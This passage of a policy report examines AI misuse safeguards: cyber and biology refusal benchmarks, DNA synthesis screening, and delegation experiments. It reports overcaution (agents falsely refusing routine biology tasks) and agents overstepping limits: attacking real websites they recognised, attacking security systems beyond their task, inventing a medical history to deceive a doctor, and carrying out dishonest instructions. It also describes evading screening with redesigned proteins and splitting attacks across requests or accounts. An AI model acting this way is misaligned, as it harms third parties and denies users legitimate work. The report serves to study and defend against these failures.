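| Offensive Action Contribution | The share of an attack that the AI would carry out | Almost none | Nearly all |
| Offensive Risk | The expected harm if the user is an attacker | Negligible | Medium |
| Technical Complexity | The expertise that the AI's work would require | 3 to 10 years' experience | 1 to 3 years' experience |
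| Defensive Benefit | How far the result could improve somebody's security | Significant | Negligible |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often honest users ask for this | Quite common | Extremely rare |

Linder and colleagues give the two ratings for Defensive Benefit and the "extremely rare". The others are illustrative.

A provider can then weigh the harm of answering against the value. The harm depends on how much more likely the answer makes an attack, which depends on both contribution and complexity, and on the risk if the attack succeeds. The value depends on the defensive benefit and on how many honest users ask. The strictest of the paper's three sample policies allows a request only if its risk is low and its benefit is at least moderate, so it allows the search and refuses the encryption. Linder and colleagues say this policy would also block many useful defensive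 requests.

The policies disagree about ambiguous requests. One sample request is for the AI to change a company's monitoring system so that large transfers to certain addresses outside working hours no longer raise an alarm. A company that makes backups at night might want this, but so would someone stealing its data. Only the most permissive of the three policies allows it.

Complexity is the oddest of the ratings because it counts both for and against helping, since expert help does more for poorly trained attackers and poorly trained defenders alike. Easy requests matter less because the user could have found the method with a search engine. That reasoning suits advice better than action. Encrypting files is easy, but an agent can do it on a thousand computers while its user is asleep. The framework counts scale under risk, so a provider applying it to agents would have to rate the risk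 of the whole job rather than of one computer.

As the framework stands, a request for guidance on an attack can get the same ratings as a request to carry it out. Linder and colleagues suggest adding a rating for this difference, because some organisations may want to permit help but forbid execution. Their proposal would count writing code as help. That seems too lenient for working attack code, which the user only has to run. In hacking, the line between information and action probably belongs just before a usable attack program, so that general explanations still count as information.

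The framework has two practical problems. Experts sometimes rated the same request differently, and a provider would have to train a classifier to imitate them. It is also applied to one request at a time, and GTG-1002's tasks each looked legitimate when judged separately. Linder and colleagues describe such a framework as necessary but not sufficient, and recommend looking at requests together.

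### What agents look at before they attack

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can gather evidence by examining the system it is about to attack. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues tested in June whether agents use that evidence (*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, 2026). Under their framework, agents should always refuse to attack red targets (government, healthcare, power grid and transport systems) and may always attack green targets (obvious exercises). All other targets are yellow, and whether agents should attack them depends on context.

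The researchers tested eight models from American companies on security flaws in websites. In the easiest test, they built 20 plain demonstration pages and gave them the addresses of real websites in the red class. Nothing real was at risk, and an agent could have seen from the pages that they were dummies. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time, and some of them explained that the address belonged to a real website.

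The next test reversed the situation by having agents work on real websites in the red class, into which the researchers had inserted realistic flawed pages hosted on their own computer. Six of the eight models refused at most 5 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had refused all the dummies, refused none of the real sites. GPT-5.2 refused most often, at 62 per cent, but usually without having examined the site. Agents looked at the target, saw what it was and declined in only 18 of 800 runs.

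| | Dummy pages at real addresses | Real websites with inserted flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Refused 100% | Refused 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Refused 85% | Refused 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Refused 100% | Refused 62% |

Jones and colleagues conclude that refusals depend almost entirely on the user's request. The researchers later cut the record off just after an agent's first look at the site and asked what the site was. Most models could often tell that it was real, but they had carried on anyway. In a related task, the models only planned an attack on a real site. When asked afterwards to justify themselves, they cited a defensive purpose in 69 per cent of their explanations, though no request had mentioned one.

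These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may be better. In a test that OpenAI modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. But that test measures whether an agent stays within its assignment, whereas Jones and colleagues studied what it does when the assignment itself is wrong. OpenAI's result is also in some tension with the UK institute's finding that an early version of Astra completed more unrequested attacks in simulation than GPT-5.6 Sol.

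The red class also hinders legitimate security work. A hospital's security staff need to attack its systems to find weak points, and an agent that always refuses would leave them to do it by hand. Jones and colleagues accept this because an agent cannot reliably verify permission. Claude Opus 4.5 said afterward that it would want to see documents proving authorisation, but people can forge these. A better solution would be to refuse red targets on ordinary accounts, with exceptions for organisations that have passed a check like Daybreak's.

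### Filters that react to words in biology

Refusals in biology show much the same weakness. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, a benchmark published in July, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a danger. One of the invented tasks is a request for help producing a toxic protein that is described only in an attached file. The request doesn't contain the word "toxin", but that word does appear in a routine request for molecules that would bind to a cobra toxin, which is a step towards an antivenom.

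Across 16 combinations of model and software, agents refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the tasks with concealed dangers. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than dangerous ones. Combinations that refused more of one kind also tended to refuse more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). Claude Opus models refused the most tasks of both kinds.

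Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model had worked on the task. The filters blocked 40 per cent of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4 per cent. Wintermute and colleagues also asked agents to judge whether a task was dangerous instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then caught roughly 15 to 20 per cent of the concealed dangers, up from 13 per cent. The gain is small and comes from few runs, because the filters blocked so many tasks, but it points in the same direction as the cyber benchmark. A model can examine the protein or the website itself, which gives it better evidence than a filter gets from reading the request.

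The benchmark makes filters look worse than they are in daily use, because the researchers picked routine tasks with alarming vocabulary and wrote dangerous ones without it. Filters would classify requests from an ordinary biologist or a careless poisoner more accurately. The researchers also don't claim that every routine task is perfectly safe. Still, the people most likely to hide a toxin in a file are skilled, and the filters are weakest against them.

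False refusals also cost more when an agent does the work, because one refusal can end a long task. If each step has the same independent chance of a false refusal, then:

Chance of finishing = (1 − chance of refusal at each step) ^ number of steps

A biologist who asks a chatbot one question will hardly notice a 1 per cent chance of refusal. But if an agent takes 50 steps to analyse her data and faces that chance at each step, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of finishing. If the chance of refusal is 2 per cent, that falls to about 36 per cent. Anthropic's practice of passing a flagged request to a weaker model reduces this problem, since the task can continue, though perhaps less well.

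### Whether actions allow narrower rules

Rules about actions can be narrower than rules about subjects, and some work without any knowledge of the user. For example, very few honest jobs require an agent to delete the records of its own activity on somebody else's server, so a provider could block that action and still explain to a student how intruders cover their tracks. But action-level rules have three weaknesses.

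The provider often can't see the target directly. An agent such as Claude Code runs commands on the user's machine, and the provider's model gets its information about the target from what that machine sends back. The user can therefore mislead the agent about what it is attacking, much as GTG-1002's operators misled Claude about who it was working for. An agent that checks its surroundings will catch careless users and avoid some honest mistakes, but it will do less against someone who has prepared those surroundings to deceive it.

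It is also difficult to confirm that a user has permission to test a system. For public websites, a provider could supply a code for the owner to put on the site, as other internet services do to confirm ownership. A security firm could ask its client to add the code before a test. This would be much harder to fake than a letter of permission, though an intruder who already controls the site could add the code himself, and the method would be harder to use for computers inside a private network.

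Harm can also be spread over many steps. Suppose an attack takes 20 requests, each of which does 5 per cent of the work, and the provider refuses any request that does more than 25 per cent. The agent completes the whole attack. If the provider instead adds up the work each account does against each target, the total passes 25 per cent at the sixth request. A hired tester would reach the same total, so at that point it is better to ask for proof of permission than to ban the account. An attacker who splits the work across four accounts, with five requests each, still never goes over the limit.

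OpenAI and Anthropic have started to look for misuse across multiple requests. OpenAI's monitoring now considers more context for high-risk users, and Anthropic says it keeps 30 days of traffic partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. But each company can connect only the requests it receives. If an attacker asks a hosted model for a plan and has a downloaded agent carry it out, the attacker never triggers a rule that restricts actions.

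Rules about what an agent may do cannot replace refusals in the most dangerous cases. Textbooks already explain how intruders usually move through a network, so withholding that explanation protects nobody. But a working method for breaking into a widely used operating system through a flaw its maker doesn't know about is dangerous once it reaches the wrong person, whoever runs it. The provider of a model like Astra, which can find such flaws, therefore has to withhold the results from people it hasn't vetted, even if its agent never touches a stranger's computer.

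## Screening at cloud laboratories and DNA synthesis companies

A provider that withholds a dangerous biological result protects people only from its own model. But a design for a virus or a toxin harms nobody until someone turns it into physical material, and people usually buy part of that work from other companies. A DNA synthesis company receives a sequence, written in the four letters that stand for DNA's building blocks, and mails the customer the matching DNA. A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers, who send instructions for its machines over the internet and get back the measurements.

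*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes DNA synthesis as a choke point because it turns digital designs into physical material. People could misuse DNA synthesis services long before AI could help them. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that in 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly checking the buyer.

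Screening orders for dangerous sequences works the same way whether an AI agent placed the order or a person did on a chatbot's advice. It also covers people who use downloaded models, whom no AI provider can monitor.

### Checking one order

Suppose a graduate student working on an antivenom orders the gene for a cobra toxin. The supplier checks who she is. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* lists the usual questions: whether the institution is legitimate, who the customer is, and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

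Software then compares her sequence with databases of known pathogens, toxins and regulated organisms. It compares both the DNA letters and the protein they would produce, since different DNA can produce the same protein. If the closest match is a dangerous sequence, the software flags the order. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes this as a limited test that rules out known dangers and their close variants. An order that passes may still be dangerous if it resembles nothing in the database.

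An employee reviews the match. Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the company looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. The student's order would probably go ahead once her university had confirmed the project, but the same order from a stranger with a private address and no explanation probably would not.

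The supplier also keeps a record. A US policy of November 2026 requires certified suppliers to keep these records for at least eight years and to report concerns they cannot resolve. Earlier guidance from the US health department, summarised in ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, recommends recording every later transfer of DNA that contains a dangerous sequence. With those transfer records, investigators could trace the student's gene if her laboratory passed it to another.

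Screening software does well on known sequences. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports a blind test that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran on the main tools. Every tool caught more than 95 per cent of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97 per cent of all sequences correctly. Most disagreements arose because a single tool defined a dangerous sequence differently from the others.

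Nearly all flags will still be false alarms, as with ChatGPT's users, because very few customers are dangerous. But a false alarm does less harm here. The supplier can hold the DNA and ask the customer about the order, which delays an honest student by a few days, whereas a mistaken report about a violent chat may send police to someone's home.

The new American policy may narrow that difference, because the screening services will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. If suppliers handled a million orders a year and the software flagged 1 per cent of them, the authorities would receive 10,000 reports, almost all about honest scientists. But the authorities could also notice when one customer's orders were flagged at several suppliers, each of which sees only its own orders.

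### What a cloud laboratory can check

A cloud laboratory can see more of a customer's work than a DNA supplier can, including which materials the customer uses, what the machines do with them and what they measure. It is in much the same position as the provider of a hosted agent, which can watch the work and halt it. The laboratory also holds the samples, which Anthropic did not when it banned scientists from Claude. If the laboratory closes an account halfway through a project, the customer keeps the data but doesn't get the material.

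Screening is harder for cloud laboratories than for DNA synthesis companies because procedures reveal less than sequences. Growing cells or purifying a protein takes much the same steps whether the protein is a medicine or a poison, so a list of forbidden steps would not work as well as a list of dangerous sequences. A cloud laboratory therefore has to rely mainly on knowing its customers and screening the genetic material they use.

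The Frontier Model Forum suggests licensing, mandatory security audits or other oversight for cloud laboratories and similar automated services, with stricter screening of sequences and users where the equipment is more capable. It also warns that rules tend to lag behind the technology and that malicious users may look for an unregulated service or build their own. Building one is expensive and hard to hide, which makes it a much more realistic option for a state than for a lone poisoner.

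A laboratory has to find out which person or institution is behind an account, and this is harder when an agent places the order, because the agent can write a plausible research plan for someone who could not have written it. A stolen account would cause the same problem as the stolen access keys that criminals used with Claude. The laboratory should therefore put more weight on evidence that the customer's software can't produce, such as confirmation from the university's biosafety office. Comparing the sequence with the database still gives the same result whoever sends it.

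### AI that runs the experiments

A cloud laboratory could do much of the bench work that novices often fail at, and an AI agent could write the instructions for its machines. Together, they might help a novice more than either would alone.

Researchers have been connecting language models to laboratory equipment since at least 2023, when Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University linked GPT-4 to laboratory robots. Their system planned and carried out well-known chemical reactions. *GPT-Lab* (2023) describes a similar system that went from a request to a finished experiment. Its model often gave wrong answers, so the researchers had to add programs that checked the output and prompted the model again, which made the system much more expensive to run.

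Later systems used the results of each experiment to choose the next. In *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025), AI agents improved a method of making DNA by proposing changes for an automated laboratory to test. By the end, each step that added a letter worked 97.7 per cent of the time on average, measured on a strand of eight letters. At that rate, only about 31 per cent of strands would be complete after 50 steps (0.977^50).

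The largest of these projects is OpenAI's work with Ginkgo Bioworks, in which GPT-5 helped to reduce the cost of making a test protein. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that the cost fell from $698 to $422 per gram over six rounds of about 6,000 mixtures each. This cost covers only the ingredients of the reaction, not the laboratory or its staff.

*Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026), a survey, describes language models that design experiments, operate the instruments, and collect and analyse the data. One of the systems it covers brings a person back into the process because goals set in advance were too rigid.

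AI design tools are improving too. Hindustan Times also reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses, in a study published in August 2026. These viruses infect only bacteria, and doctors may one day use such viruses as treatments.

Expert teams ran all of these projects with laboratories they controlled or had partnered with, so none of them shows that a beginner could get a commercial laboratory to make something dangerous. But the projects show that hands-on laboratory work by people matters less than it did in 2023.

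### Proteins that AI has redesigned

DNA synthesis companies' screening software checks whether an ordered sequence resembles a known hazard, and AI can reduce that resemblance. Many toxins are proteins, and AI design tools can propose a protein with a different sequence that should fold into nearly the same shape. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian, et al., 2025) tested whether screening software would flag DNA encoding such redesigned proteins.

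Researchers used openly available AI software to produce more than 75,000 variants of dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands passed undetected. The team then worked with the companies behind the systems to repair them. GlobalSpec reports that the repaired systems caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

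The 97 per cent applies only to the variants that seemed most likely to keep working like the originals, so the remaining 3 per cent is not a share of all 75,000. The variants were computer predictions and the researchers made none of them, so it is unclear how many would be harmful. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggests that the design tools may not yet be good enough to produce a protein that still works and escapes the repaired software.

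Much of the same team tested whether the repaired tools also recognise redesigned proteins when an order contains only short pieces of them (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). They used about 700,000 pieces from 5,505 dangerous designs and about 170,000 from harmless ones. Without further changes, two of the four tools reliably caught the dangerous designs from pieces as short as the new American policy covers. The third missed too many dangerous designs and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

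This is encouraging, but the test was easier than it sounds because it used only designs that at least three of the four tools had already caught when screened whole. It therefore shows that a tool which recognises a design can usually recognise it in pieces too, but it provides little evidence about designs the tools had missed. The four tools' scores also still differed considerably, and a supplier may not know which tool suits the threats it faces.

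Several of the researchers work for companies that make the screening software or sell DNA, so they have an interest in showing that the repairs worked. Their involvement also made quick repairs possible, and the companies sent these out before the first study appeared. The researchers share the detailed data only with people who apply through IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation based in Geneva. This slows independent checks, but publishing a list of what gets past the software would be worse.

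Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. If AI could design a working toxin that resembles nothing known, the software would have nothing to compare it with. Some groups have begun developing tools to predict what a sequence does, but nobody can yet use them on real orders. For now, a supplier's other protection against an unfamiliar sequence is knowing the customer.

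### The rules in late 2026

As recently as 2024, no country legally required DNA suppliers to screen orders, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which represents most of the world market, voluntarily followed a common protocol. Under a framework published that year, the United States asked scientists with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers could choose their own screening software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

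The White House replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check its customers and use a NIST-verified tool to screen orders of 50 or more letters, down from 200 in the 2024 framework. NIST will also send test orders to see whether suppliers and tools catch them. A scientist who breaks the rule can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

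| | Rule | Whom it binds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Loss of funding, and exclusion for up to five years |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | None |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act of December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Nobody yet, but it would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5 per cent of yearly worldwide revenue |

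Mehta and Hopkins describe the British guidance and the European proposal, under which member states would audit suppliers. *Closing the implementation gap* argues for one European framework and notes that IBBIS already offers free screening software. Small suppliers therefore can't easily object to the cost of the software, though they would still have to pay staff to review the matches.

All of these rules concern DNA and the machines that make it. They apply to a cloud laboratory when it buys or sells genetic material, but they set no standard for the other experiments it runs.

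*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in Science, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who sees real progress in the new policy's move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST has the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to make misuse harder, but also to add a great deal of work for universities' biosafety officers.

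The policy's largest weakness is that it covers only federally funded research. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that federal money pays for about 75 per cent of American life sciences research, but a person planning a poisoning is unlikely to have a federal grant. The policy reaches that person only if the supplier also screens its private customers, which is optional. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will do this. A company that sells mainly to universities probably will, since one system for every order is simpler than two, but a company with only private customers has little reason to.

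Bills in both houses of Congress could close the gap. The Senate version would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and cover every supplier, reseller and maker of synthesis machines, whoever the buyer is.

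Unusually, the industry wants mandatory screening. Gammack calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system", in which a company that skips screening can win the order. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Their support is welcome but requires little of them, since the work would fall on DNA suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones and may gain from rules that burden their competitors.

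### What screening is worth

Screening compares well with refusals on Anderljung and Hazell's test. The chatbot filter in the earlier example had a Targetedness Ratio of 18. Suppose that screening catches 95 per cent of dangerous orders and delays 3 per cent of the others, and that each delay costs an honest customer a twentieth of the order's value. The ratio is then about 630 (95 ÷ 3, multiplied by 1 ÷ 0.05).

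If half of the dangerous customers find a supplier that doesn't check, the ratio falls to about 320. At that ratio, if only one order in a million were dangerous, screening would be worthwhile as long as a dangerous order did at least 3,200 times as much harm as an ordinary order does good. A deliberate epidemic would do far more harm than that. The numbers are invented, but the conclusion would hold even if they were wrong by a factor of ten.

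DNA suppliers have an advantage over chatbot filters because they judge an order for a particular piece of DNA from a particular person, and very few people have a reason to own dangerous DNA. A chatbot filter checks words that students, novelists and doctors also use. Chatbot refusals still matter for chemical weapons, explosives and hacking, which need no synthetic DNA. Wintermute and colleagues treat refusal and DNA screening as separate layers of protection that cannot replace each other.

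AI providers could also help the suppliers. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing information about how people misuse AI in biology and helping to build better screening tools. Naming individuals would be more delicate, because a supplier that knew which biologists Anthropic had banned might refuse to sell them DNA for legitimate work.

### Suppliers that do not screen and machines already sold

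A customer turned away by one supplier can try another, which is one reason for suppliers to follow the same standard. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China and warns that customers could send their orders to countries with laxer rules. China has no national screening policy, though Mehta and Hopkins note that large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the industry consortium and say they screen. American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of purchases worldwide. Mehta and Hopkins think that rules for the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. A rule that binds only federally funded buyers will affect fewer orders.

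Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, sets goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026). More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

An example shows how much those goals would achieve. Suppose that somebody picks suppliers at random and that each supplier that screens has a 90 per cent chance of catching a dangerous order. Then:

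Chance that at least one order gets through = 1 − (1 − chance that one order gets through) ^ number of attempts

| Suppliers that screen | One attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 28% | 63% | 81% |
| 95% | 15% | 37% | 54% |
| 100% | 10% | 27% | 41% |

The last two columns are somewhat too pessimistic, since suppliers that use the same software will tend to catch the same orders. Still, reporting matters about as much as coverage. If the first flag sends an investigator to the customer, only the first column applies. A dangerous customer is about as likely to succeed with 80 per cent coverage and prompt reports as with full coverage and three unreported attempts.

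Sentinel Bio also wants "strategic ambiguity", meaning that outsiders shouldn't be able to tell which suppliers are likely to let an order through. This conflicts with certification, because scientists with federal funding have to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone else who finds out can limit their search to the others. A national law that covered every supplier would remove the conflict, at least within that country.

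Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. In 2026 RAND evaluated how well AI agents could obtain DNA with them, and Mehta and Hopkins cite the work as a sign that AI is now relevant to obtaining materials. The new American policy requires the machine to block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. This makes the machine resemble a hosted model, because someone other than the user can refuse each request.

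Older machines are more like open-weight models. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies to newly sold machines, and that many others are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange those machines but doesn't require it. Unlike a downloaded model, a machine can't be copied, it wears out, and its owner has to keep buying the chemicals it uses. The number of machines outside the policy should therefore fall over the years without any new law.

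### Laboratories that need no supplier

Gronvall also notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. A laboratory that already keeps a virus can change it with ordinary equipment, without placing an order that software would flag. Screening is therefore weakest against trained people with samples and a well-equipped laboratory.

Most of the biologists in Anthropic's misuse report seem to have been of that kind. Any who ordered DNA would probably have passed a customer check, because they worked at real institutions and could describe a plausible purpose. The supplier would have had to judge, as Anthropic did, whether the research was for medicine or for a weapon, but with less evidence than the thousands of messages Anthropic had.

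Screening is more effective against novices, who have no virus to start from and no institution to vouch for them. A supplier's check and a model's refusal therefore partly protect against the same danger. This overlap is useful because the two fail for different reasons. For example, a jailbreak that gets past a model's classifier doesn't affect a DNA supplier's screening.

The remaining checks on experts with their own laboratories are mostly local, such as biosafety committees, vetting of staff who work with dangerous organisms, and colleagues who notice something odd. Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would help in an epidemic, whether natural or deliberate.

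## Who sets the agent's goals: delegation experiments and misuse by owners

People who want to do harm on a large scale usually need help, and some of those they ask will refuse. If an AI agent takes a helper's place, that check remains only if the agent also refuses.

Autonomous agents may therefore pass misuse on to whoever sets their goals instead of preventing it.

### Cheating through a machine

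Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. They ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

In the main task, participants watched ten rolls of a die in private and reported each result, earning one US cent per point. An honest participant would earn 35 cents on average, and one who always reported a six would earn 60. The sums are small, but earlier research found that behaviour in this task predicts dishonesty in everyday life, such as travelling without a ticket.

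The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a machine do it.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Chose the number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Picked an honest, a sometimes inflated or an always-six set of past reports | About 50% |
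| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

A participant who cheats by writing rules has to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die shows a one. With the dial, the participant asks for profit and leaves the machine to work out the lie. Köbis and colleagues think the dial makes cheating easier because people don't have to see themselves as dishonest. They had not expected honesty to fall among people who wrote rules.

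Some participants may have misjudged what a middle setting on the dial would do. But the result held when the researchers changed the dial's labels, and between a third and a half of the people who only set a goal cheated as much as they could. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why they chose maximum profit.

The dial is the closest of the four to how people use agents, because agents are meant to spare users from planning the steps. Someone who tells an agent to get concert tickets by any means is doing much the same as a participant who sets the dial to profit.

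### Whether the agent obeys

Because language models take instructions in ordinary words, the researchers could give people and machines the same job. They had 390 participants write instructions for a human agent and for an AI model, and recruited another 975 people to act as the human agents, with a bonus for following the instructions. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants did not ask for more cheating from machines than from people.

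The researchers repeated the experiment with a tax task, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. A 35 per cent tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross. This time participants did ask for slightly more dishonesty from machines than from human agents. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and human agents to declare 85.0 per cent.

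Human and machine agents both followed nearly all the honest instructions, but they responded very differently to instructions to cheat as much as possible.

| Fully dishonest instructions carried out | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income for tax | 26% | 61% |

Most of the human agents gave up a bonus rather than lie for a stranger. The difference between human and AI agents remained when the researchers gave each the instructions meant for the other.

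Delegation can therefore increase dishonesty in several ways:

Dishonest acts = tasks delegated × share of instructions that are dishonest × share of those that the agent carries out

Suppose people delegate 1,000 tasks and 10 per cent of the instructions are fully dishonest. At the die-roll rates, human agents would carry out 42 of the dishonest instructions and GPT-4 would carry out 93. If cheap agents lead people to delegate three times as many tasks, GPT-4 would carry out 279, more than six times the human figure. A vague interface, such as the dial, would also raise the share of dishonest instructions. Köbis and colleagues note, however, that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

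The experiments tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all far behind the best models of late 2026, so the 93 per cent figure can't be assumed to hold for current agents. The results on warnings may be more likely to hold. The experiments tried three messages, from a general reminder about fairness to an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, and put each either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's own. The explicit ban at the end of the user's instructions worked best, which is discouraging for providers because they cannot write a separate ban for every kind of cheating. It may be easier to keep the option of not delegating, since 74 per cent of participants in both experiments said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

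### Newer agents on real phones

*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a phone by reading the screen and tapping. The title refers to a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical history to get a prescription from an online doctor. The researchers wrote 1,381 harmful tasks for 27 ordinary apps, based on real violations of six laws and regulations. They ran 50 of these tasks on a real phone, where a reviewer checked every action and blocked any that would have done harm.

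| | Refused at the first step, all tasks | Refused at the first step, fraud tasks | Refused on a real phone | Completed on a real phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9% | 41.7% | 76% | 6% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro (ByteDance) | 7.5% | 2.8% | 20% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 1.4% | 14% | 86% |
| AutoGLM-Phone (open) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (open) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 78% |

None of the open models refused more than 2.2 per cent of the tasks at the first step. The commercial agents mostly refused insults and threats, where the wording of the task made the harm obvious. Except for GPT-5.4, they did worst on tasks that look innocent on the screen, such as sending a fraudulent message that looks like an ordinary one.

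Failure to recognise harm explains only part of this. When the researchers asked GUI-Owl whether the instructions were harmful, it recognised 68.8 per cent of them, yet it carried out almost all the same instructions when given them as tasks. Jones and colleagues similarly found that hacking agents could often tell that a website was real but attacked it anyway. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that Claude, too, was more susceptible to harmful misuse when it operated a computer through the screen.

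GPT-5.4's results show that a developer can do much better. A model that refuses so often may also turn away honest users, as the biology benchmark suggested. But the difference between refusing 76 per cent of harmful tasks and 14 per cent comes largely from how each company built its model.

GUI-Owl took an average of 58 seconds per task, compared with 78 seconds for the researchers doing the tasks by hand. It runs on a single consumer graphics card. The commercial agents were slower than people and cost between 4 and 22 US cents per task. A fraudster who would once have hired many people to send messages can use these agents instead.

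These experiments suggest that autonomy lets whoever sets an agent's goals misuse it more easily. Having a person approve the agent's work doesn't prevent this if that person shares the goal, as the spies did when they approved Claude's break-ins in the GTG-1002 campaign. Agents can also do harm that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, but that danger is in addition to deliberate misuse.

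In principle, an agent could be a better check than a person. Nobody can bribe it or threaten its family, and a provider that improves the agent's refusals improves them in every copy it hosts. Whether agents prevent misuse therefore depends on what they refuse, which their owners mostly decide.

### Weak actors and powerful owners

People use the word "misuse" for two dangers that call for different remedies. One is that AI gives weak actors new power, for example by helping a small sect make a biological weapon it could not make by itself. This is most serious where attack is easier than defence, since otherwise the same AI would also help defenders. The other is that people who are already powerful use AI they rightfully control to gain far more power over everyone else. For example, a head of government might use it to stay in office illegally, or the chief executive of an AI company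 might use it to dominate a country's politics.

Refusals, monitoring and revocation address the first danger. They do much less about the second, because the provider also sets agents' goals, and so does a state that can command the provider.

| Who sets the goal | Refusal | Monitoring | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scammer with an account | Blocks the requests that the model recognises | Can reveal a pattern across many requests | Ends the scammer's access |
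| The provider's leaders | They can order a version that does not refuse | The staff who watch work for them | They would have to cut themselves off |
| A government that commands the provider | It can demand the same version | It may demand the records for itself | It can have other people cut off |

Better computer security does not solve the problem either, because it protects a model from theft, and the provider's leaders don't need to steal it.

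Providers already run models without their usual restraints. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to switch off its classifiers for the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face attack. A state can also make a provider act quickly, as the United States did when it ordered restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026, though nothing suggests that it wanted to misuse them.

Refusals can still hinder an insider. A chief executive who wanted help with a plot would have to get hold of a version of the model that complies, because the ordinary one would decline. If that requires the approval of several people and leaves a record, the plot becomes harder to hide. These safeguards work best against flagrant crimes. They would hardly slow a government that used agents to compile files on its critics, because each step would look like ordinary office work.

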